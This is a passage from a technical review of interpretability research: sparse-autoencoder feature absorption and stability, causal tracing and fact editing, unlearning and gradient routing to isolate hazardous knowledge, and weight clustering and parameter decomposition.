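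Absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once they had removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction. The "short" feature was therefore representing the first letter in place of the general feature.

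As in the example of colours and shapes, the cause is that the autoencoder can use fewer active features. "Short" always starts with S, so one feature can represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general concept was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the general feature stayed inactive whenever the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general concept.

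Absorption can make a concept look more localised than it is. If the test words don't include "short", ablating the "starts with S" feature will seem to remove the concept completely. In the artificial data, the same ablation would leave the concept in place in one case out of five. Ablating the specific feature as well would fix this, but would also remove whatever else that feature represents.

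The scattering comes at least partly from the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues also trained linear probes, which find the single direction in a layer that best identifies each letter. On average, the probes did better than the best single feature in any of the dictionaries they tested for Gemma. The model can therefore have a usable direction for a letter even when the dictionary has no reliable feature for it. Absorption increased with dictionary size and with sparsity, so a larger dictionary would not fix this.

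### Do two training runs find the same features?

Autoencoders start from random weights, so a dictionary also depends on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder vector and its direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. In Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features.

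This is far from the 94% that Leask and colleagues found. Their dictionaries were mostly smaller, they compared only the directions, and they used a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed that the design matters. They compared dictionaries of 16,384 features for one layer of GPT-2, matching features by direction alone:

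| Autoencoder design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible design also explained the least variance. For TopK, more training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%.

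The unstable features affect the model less. Gerasimov and colleagues masked some stable features, and then four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Masking the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

The subspace that a group of features spans may reappear from one run to the next even when the individual features do not. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing 80 features with directions of their own and 20 that lay in one plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026)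 likewise argues that a concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of features.

In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. This suggests that the runs differ partly in their basis for a shared subspace. But that subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so knowing that a concept lies in it does little to narrow down the concept's location. The researchers caution that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

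*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) treats low agreement between runs as a sign that an autoencoder is unlikely to converge on a well-defined set of true features. Low agreement can also indicate that a network is random, even if its features are easy to describe. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

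It may be easier to establish how concentrated a function is than which features carry it. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physical equations. Matched features from different autoencoder runs had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks themselves.

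### Groups of features

A dictionary may also be too fine to show modules that consist of many features. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such groups, which they called "lobes", in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then computed how strongly the presence of each feature in a block correlated with the presence of every other, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the features into a number of groups that they chose.

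When the features were divided into two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, although the grouping had not used the directions. These groups matched groups based on direction more closely than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations.

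That number rules out chance, but with thousands of features even a modest match can be extremely statistically significant. It also gives no reason to prefer two groups over three. Splitting and absorption might explain part of the match. If many specific code features each contain some of a general "code" direction, they will point in similar directions because of how the autoencoder was trained. Li and colleagues measured selectivity and geometry but did not ablate the lobes, so it is still unknown whether the model could lose its code lobe and still write English.

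Later work found groups of features in other models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. It reports 141 groups of features that are active together and have clear biological identities, with 6 to 12 groups in each of 18 layers. But the number of groups depends partly on the resolution the analyst chooses for the clustering method, as it does with brain graphs.

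The groups also depend on how similarity is measured. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) grouped GPT-2 features by the words that occur together near their strongest activations. This produced families, such as code-like templates and punctuation patterns, that did not appear when the same features were grouped by direction. In Gemma, by contrast, Li and colleagues found the lobe for code and mathematics with all five measures of joint activity they tried, which makes that group more credible than the exact borders of the others.

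### Nested dictionaries

An analyst can avoid choosing a single size by training several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activity by themselves, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

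loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m features. (Their design limits the number of active features directly, so there is no sparsity penalty.)

This discourages absorption, which occurred in ordinary dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the general feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. Suppose that the activity on "Lily" is the sum of a "female" direction and a "Lily" direction, again perpendicular and of length 1, and that the first group contains only the general feature. The squared error of the first reconstruction is 2 if that feature is inactive and 1 if it is active. The general feature therefore remains useful even when a later group contains a specific one.

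| Test on Gemma 2 2B, about 40 active features per token | Ordinary dictionary | Nested dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionaries also did better when Bussmann and colleagues ablated the features for one class and measured the effect on classifiers for that class and for others. This comes closer to testing modularity than the absorption rate does, and the result suggests that some of the apparent mixing in ordinary dictionaries comes from how they are trained. The nested dictionaries took about 50% longer to train.

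Nesting does not determine which features are right. The analyst still picks the five sizes, and Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that nested dictionaries do not guarantee the same features from one run to the next. They trained such dictionaries repeatedly, each time selecting the features that contributed most to the model's predictions and copying their encoder vectors, frozen, into the next run. They ended with a core of 197 features. The core shows which features stay useful when the rest of the dictionary changes, but because their encoder vectors were carried over, it gives little evidence that independent runs would produce them.

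### Choosing a size for a purpose

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task, since their own tests found no single best size. When they used one feature to detect a property such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size.

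This advice works well when the task has its own measure of success, such as removing a concept without side effects, but it is riskier when the question is whether a network is modular. An analyst who tries eight dictionaries and reports the one with the cleanest separation is more likely to find one by chance, and should repeat the ablations on new examples and with dictionaries trained from other seeds.

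## Facts and hazardous knowledge: locating them by layer, neuron and mechanism

A developer who wants to correct a fact in a language model or remove hazardous knowledge from it usually has to change the model's weights, and it would help to know which ones. Researchers have looked for facts in single neurons, layers, and the mechanism that retrieves them.

### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

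In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons that express a fact when a model fills in a blank in a sentence. They picked out neurons with an attribution method. Suppressing or amplifying those neurons changed how strongly the model expressed the fact. They also tried to update and erase facts through these neurons, but called those studies preliminary. They cautioned that a fill-in-the-blank test can miss knowledge that a model expresses less directly.

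Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts by layer instead. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they record the activity at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
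3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but set the activity in one place back to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that place is

IE = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

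The MLP and attention figures, however, describe windows of ten consecutive layers rather than single layers. Restoring one MLP output at a time had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten layers together and plotted the result at the middle of the window.

### What the window does to the location

A window can produce a peak even when no layer is special. Suppose layers 11 to 20 each add 1 to the log-odds of the right answer, the other layers add nothing, and the log-odds in the corrupted run are −5.

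| Layers restored | Relevant layers among them | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7% |
| Any one of layers 11 to 20 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 4 to 13 (plotted at 8) | 3 | 12% |
| 6 to 15 (plotted at 10) | 5 | 50% |
| 8 to 17 (plotted at 12) | 7 | 88% |
| 11 to 20 (plotted at 15) | 10 | 99% |

A plot of single layers would be low and flat from layer 11 to layer 20. A plot of ten-layer windows peaks at layer 15, although that layer contributes no more than its neighbours. Part of this peak comes from measuring effects as changes in probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that most effects add up in the model's raw scores (logits), while probability exaggerates effects near a threshold.

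*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the effect of restoring a window of layers together in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window may block corrupted information from passing through those layers, or that several layers may together do something that none does alone.

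The type of corruption also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, for example changing the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, the peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, though they do not claim that the noise results are illusory.

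Windows also distort results near the ends of a network. With a window of ten, testing "layer 1" means restoring layers 1 to 5, while testing "layer 5" means restoring layers 1 to 10, which favours layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) found that the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers as they narrowed the window. The apparent location of a fact therefore depends partly on how many layers the analyst restores at once.

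### Does the traced layer show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts with a method called ROME. It treats W₂, the second matrix of an MLP block, as a memory that returns a stored vector (the value) when given another vector (the key). The key k\* is the activity of the block's neurons at the end of the subject's name. To make the matrix W return a new value v\* for this key, ROME computes

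Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimises the change to other stored values. On one standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited facts.

Successful edits seem to confirm the location, but only if edits elsewhere would work less well. Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, using 652 facts it could complete correctly. Many of the facts had their traced peak outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and computed

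rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. They then compared the score with the tracing effect at the same layer, using windows of five. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

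This comparison somewhat understates the value of tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. The other experiments are better evidence because Hase and colleagues tried five goals, each with four editing methods, and in many of these combinations the choice of layer explained much less of the variance.

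| Goal of the edit | Variance explained by the layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the fact with a false one | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Produce the answer from the corrupted run | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Erase the fact | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Strengthen the fact | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Produce the right answer despite a corrupted subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

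Tracing helped most with the last goal, which imitates causal tracing but has little practical use, and least with replacing and erasing facts, which developers are more likely to want to do. The conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it cannot be explained by facts being spread thinly over the network. The study covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

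### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, whereas editing requires knowing where a change will alter the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose that layer 15 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and that an edit at layer 6 adds 5 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", even though layer 15 still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues propose that edits override stored facts in roughly this way, and that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

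Removing knowledge is harder than editing it, because an edit can override the answer while leaving the old information in place. Restoring a part's clean activity can show that the part is sufficient to bring the answer back, but not that it is necessary. If two layers hold copies of a fact, restoring either one recovers the answer, but deleting only one changes nothing. Hase and colleagues also tried setting activity to zero in a clean run, which is closer to deletion, but this predicted the success of edits no better than restoring activity did.

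The layer to which a fact is traced appears to be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 of one model, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Moir* (2026), the peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

How useful tracing is for choosing which layer to edit seems to vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it was measured across layers, while they tested whether tracing predicts the best layer for an individual fact.

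Any gain from tracing can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 at its last three layers, at traced layers, or at layers chosen separately for each input. These scored 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively on the measure of generalisation that differed most, but the layers chosen for each input did worst on another. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined tracing with tests on the weights to identify MLP layers, and found those layers important for selectively removing what a model knows about particular people.

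### Choosing the mechanism that looks up the fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can help unlearning if it targets the right stage of the computation. In their account, early MLP layers look up information about a subject, and later parts extract what the prompt asks for and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out the later parts. An unlearning method that changes those parts may break only one route from the knowledge to the answer.

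They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. To find the lookup stage, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activity. They chose the MLP layers over which the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B). They then trained only the selected parts of the model to forget the sport of every basketball player. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained the same number of parameters.

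| Parts that training could change | Basketball facts still recalled, original wording | Still recalled, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Accuracy on the other athletes stayed at 98% or higher in every case. With attribution patching, the removal looked perfect until the researchers changed the question format.

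In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. They then retrained each model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half, to see whether the edit had removed the knowledge or only hidden it. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned in models edited at traced components, compared with about 20% in those edited at the lookup layers. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by output effects.

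Unit size does not explain the contrast between the two kinds of localisation. Recovery was also high when causal tracing could select only MLP layers. In that case, both methods used the same kind of unit and the same number of parameters but picked different layers.

The advantage of editing the lookup layers over not localising is less certain. The appendix describes editing the whole model, all MLP layers or random components as "competitive" with the lookup layers in the retraining test. Much of the reported gap may therefore reflect how poorly editing the traced components worked. On a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% with any method, so this test could hardly distinguish between them. None of the facts were hazardous, and an athlete's sport is much simpler than a body of technical knowledge.

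### Assigning knowledge to a part during training

Ordinary training may never produce a part that can be removed cleanly. Li and Subramani, for example, found that removing one task's component circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. A developer can instead choose the part in advance and train the model to store the knowledge there.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Training normally adjusts every weight according to its gradient. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, and no gradient flows through parts where the mask is zero. In one demonstration, the researchers let updates from the word "California" reach only one coordinate of the residual stream in 13 of a model's layers. Related words that they had not routed, such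 as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", also became aligned with that coordinate, so training had fitted a concept to an axis that the researchers had picked.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data "absorption". Labelled examples create features in the chosen part of the network that also help to predict unlabelled examples on the same subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. This matters because labels are never complete. One experiment tried to remove the topic of forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When some of the stories on that topic had no label, routing removed more of the topic than filtering out the labelled stories did, though the model became worse at other stories.

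The results were less clear-cut in a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's prediction loss by 1.69 on biology text from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal became selective only after a short repair on ordinary text and limited retraining on biology, which left increases of 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text.

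In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking. Examples labelled as the target subject update only the designated parameters. Examples labelled as safe pass through the model with those parameters set to zero, so the other parameters must learn to work without them. Unlabelled examples train the whole model.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They then deleted these heads and neurons and measured how much retraining the model needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology.

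| How the model lost its biology | Retraining steps to return to normal |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's representations of the subject | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking, then deletion | 350 |

Deleting the designated part was therefore about as durable as never training on the articles. The penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. In a separate model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. All these models are very small, though, and were too weak for tests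 of dangerous capabilities, so the researchers measured prediction loss instead.

Later work used larger models and larger units. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports results close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in an 800-million-parameter model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied selective gradient masking in only some training steps, to produce models in which the target subject was mixed with other knowledge to varying degrees. It reports that unlearning did more collateral damage in models where the subject was more entangled with other knowledge.

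These methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. In these models, each layer has many separate MLPs (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, copies the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. It then trains only the copies on hazardous text, and only the original experts on general text, with the copies switched off. The copies form a module that can be deleted, but some hazardous knowledge remained in the rest of the model, so Jin and colleagues also applied a light version of RMU.

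In one version of Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3. The researchers then compared REX with RMU alone over 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored 83.2% on the biology questions.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
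| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Fine-tuning differed between the two methods. REX puts the extra experts back during fine-tuning so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model, then deletes them again before release. The comparison is relevant to a developer's own training before release. It does not show how the public model would respond to fine-tuning by other people, which a safety argument about openly released weights would have to address.

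## Cutting up the weights: clusters of neurons and weight components

Gradient routing puts a subject into a part of the network the developer has picked. An ordinary network might already be divided into parts, visible in its weights as groups of strongly connected neurons. If so, an analyst could find them without running the network.

### From weights to clusters

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the inputs and outputs. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the size of the weight between them, ignoring the sign. They scored a division into k groups by its normalised cut:

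n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of the edges leaving group i) / (total degree of group i)

A neuron's degree is the combined strength of its edges. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group, so a low value means well-separated groups.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged in an upper and a lower row. Each neuron has a weight of 3 to the next neuron in its own row and a weight of 1 to the next neuron in the other row. The degrees of the neurons in each row sum to 16, of which 4 comes from connections to the other row. Treating the rows as groups gives an n-cut of 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5, so a quarter of the total connection weight is between groups. If the two hidden neurons swap groups, the n-cut rises to 1.5.

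Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to look for the division with the lowest n-cut. This method solves an easier version of the problem. It starts from the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A contains the edge strengths and D the degrees, and finds the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. The algorithm uses a neuron's k numbers as its coordinates and groups neurons that lie close together.

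Any network with unequal weights will show some clustering, so the researchers also clustered control versions with the weights shuffled within each layer. With 12 clusters, large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, were more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The researchers also removed 90% of the weights from small networks trained on handwritten digits, then varied the number of clusters. The table gives the average share of connection strength that leads out of a cluster. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step.

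| Clusters | Trained without dropout | Shuffled | Trained with dropout | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 51% | 46% | 51% |
| 7 | 65% | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 71% | 74% | 67% | 74% |

Nearly all of these networks were more clusterable than all 320 shuffled versions. With two clusters, however, none was significantly more clusterable than chance, so whether the networks look modular depends on the granularity. The differences are also small. Even in the most clusterable networks, about half or more of the connection strength runs between clusters, so the clusters are far from being parts that someone could study separately.

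The graph can also hide modules entirely. Suppose a network takes in a and b, mixes them in the two-neuron layer described earlier, and then recovers them. All its weights have the same size, 1/√2, and even the best division into two groups leaves half the total connection strength running between the groups. Rotating the layer's axes, however, separates a and b perfectly. The input b reaches the output for a along two paths, whose effects of +1/2 and −1/2 cancel. The graph doesn't show this cancellation because it ignores the signs of the weights.

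### Do the clusters have separate functions?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up on six kinds of image network, Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether such clusters have functions of their own. They clustered neurons by their weights or by the correlations between their activity, then split each cluster into groups by layer. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

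One test measured the importance of a group of neurons as the accuracy the network lost when they were deleted. Clusters were among the most important groups more often than chance predicts, but the typical cluster wasn't always more important than a random group. In VGG networks trained on small photographs, for example, deleting weight-based clusters did less damage on average than deleting random groups.

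The other tests measured coherence, or whether a group's neurons work on the same thing. If a cluster handles particular classes of image, deleting it should harm some classes much more than others. The clusters mostly failed this test. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, deleting the average cluster harmed the classes more evenly than deleting a random group of neurons. Weak overall damage cannot fully explain this, because in the larger VGG-16 network, deleting clusters did more damage than deleting random groups, and the damage was still less specific to a class.

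The clusters might instead detect features that many classes share, such as textures. To test this, Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible. In the two large VGG networks, weight-based clusters responded roughly 10% to 20% more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs. Activity-based clusters often passed this test too, but that is less informative because the method groups neurons that tend to be active together.

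### Same inputs or same outputs

Whether two neurons belong together may depend on which side of them an analyst looks at:

| Neuron | Responds to | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input a | Output y |
| 2 | Input a | Output z |
| 3 | Input b | Output y |
| 4 | Input b | Output z |

Grouping these neurons by what drives them puts 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while grouping them by what they affect puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

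Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two approaches in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. One of their "upstream" measures was how strongly two neurons' activity varies together across inputs. One of their "downstream" measures was how similarly the two neurons affect the network's outputs y:

upstream similarity = |covariance of hᵢ and hⱼ|

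downstream similarity = |average over inputs of Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂hⱼ)|

They used eight measures of similarity between neurons, four upstream and four downstream. For each, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q. Different upstream measures usually gave similar groupings, as did different downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. The units, basis and search method stayed the same, so the differences in modules came only from the definition of similarity.

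The disagreement also appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it slightly, so it seems to come more from the measures than from anything the networks learned. The agreement among upstream measures, however, appeared only with training.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q more than any other setting they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Q rose because dropout made neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies of one another. They suggest this may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. A high Q can therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

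### Training the clusters apart

If ordinary networks have poorly separated clusters, a developer could train for better ones. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured separation as the share of squared weight that lies within clusters:

C = Σ(within clusters) W²ᵢⱼ / Σ(all) W²ᵢⱼ

Random clusters of equal size score 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on small photographs, the best division into two that they found scored only 0.6, against 0.5 for chance. They then rewarded a high C during training:

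loss = task loss − λC

The researchers fixed four equal-sized clusters in advance because starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting benefit. A one-layer transformer learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) even when its clusters were fully separated.

Separating the clusters made circuits smaller. For each class of photograph, the researchers removed every connection that the network didn't need. The circuits that remained had, on average, 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the separated one. Connections between clusters made up less than 0.4% of all parameters, so deleting them cannot by itself account for the difference.

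But the clusters did not become more specialised. In the photograph network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but an ordinary network divided in the same arbitrary way showed similar specialisation. When the team fine-tuned the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, neither the separated version nor the ordinary one had clusters that specialised in a branch of chemistry, and the separated version performed worse.

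Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may operate at the wrong granularity. Another possible explanation is the training objective, which favors weights that stay inside a cluster but, unlike gradient routing, does nothing to keep one task's computation in one cluster.

### Splitting weights instead of grouping neurons

All these methods assign each neuron to a single cluster, so they cannot divide a neuron that serves two functions. Parameter decomposition can, because it writes the network's full list of weights, θ, as a sum of weight components:

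θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a list as long as θ, so it can involve many neurons in several layers, and two components can use different portions of the same weight.

Many sums would give the same total. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, chose among them using the principle of minimum description length, by which the best account of something is the shortest. They made three demands: the components must add up to the original network, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to minimise three losses:

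faithfulness loss = mean squared difference between θ and Σ P_c

minimality loss = D( f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)) )

simplicity loss = Σ(active c) Σ(matrices l) Σₘ |λ_c,l,m|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

In the second line, f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x, κ(x) is the sum of the few components with the largest estimated effect on that output, and D measures how far apart the two outputs are. In the third line, the λs are the singular values of a component's matrices. Penalising them in this way favours low-rank matrices. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and higher-rank matrices involve more directions.

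### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tried the method on the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which pass more features than they have dimensions through a narrow layer:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five features and two dimensions, W has two rows and five columns. Column c is the direction that stores feature c, and the five columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose that each has a squared length of 1.447 and that every entry of b is −0.447. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the outputs are:

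- Feature 1: 1.447 − 0.447 = 1
- The two neighbouring features: 1.447 × cos 72° − 0.447 = 0
- The two far features: 1.447 × cos 144° − 0.447 = −1.62, which ReLU turns into 0

Setting the other four columns to zero gives exactly the same final output, so this input needs only column 1. The next table compares four ways of cutting up W, assuming no column lies along an axis.

| Way of cutting W | Number of pieces | Pieces needed for one feature | Total rank of those pieces |
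|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it whole | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One piece per hidden neuron | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One piece per feature | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One piece per weight | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Cutting W by feature scores better on the criterion than cutting it more coarsely or more finely, so here the criterion determines the granularity without anyone specifying that there are five features. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could return at most two pieces because W has rank two.

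The components Braun and colleagues recovered pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. Training was unreliable in such a small network and required a special adjustment, but training worked better with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

In a harder test, a network had to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also included part of a second function. This mixing became more common when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers.

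### From toy networks to a language model

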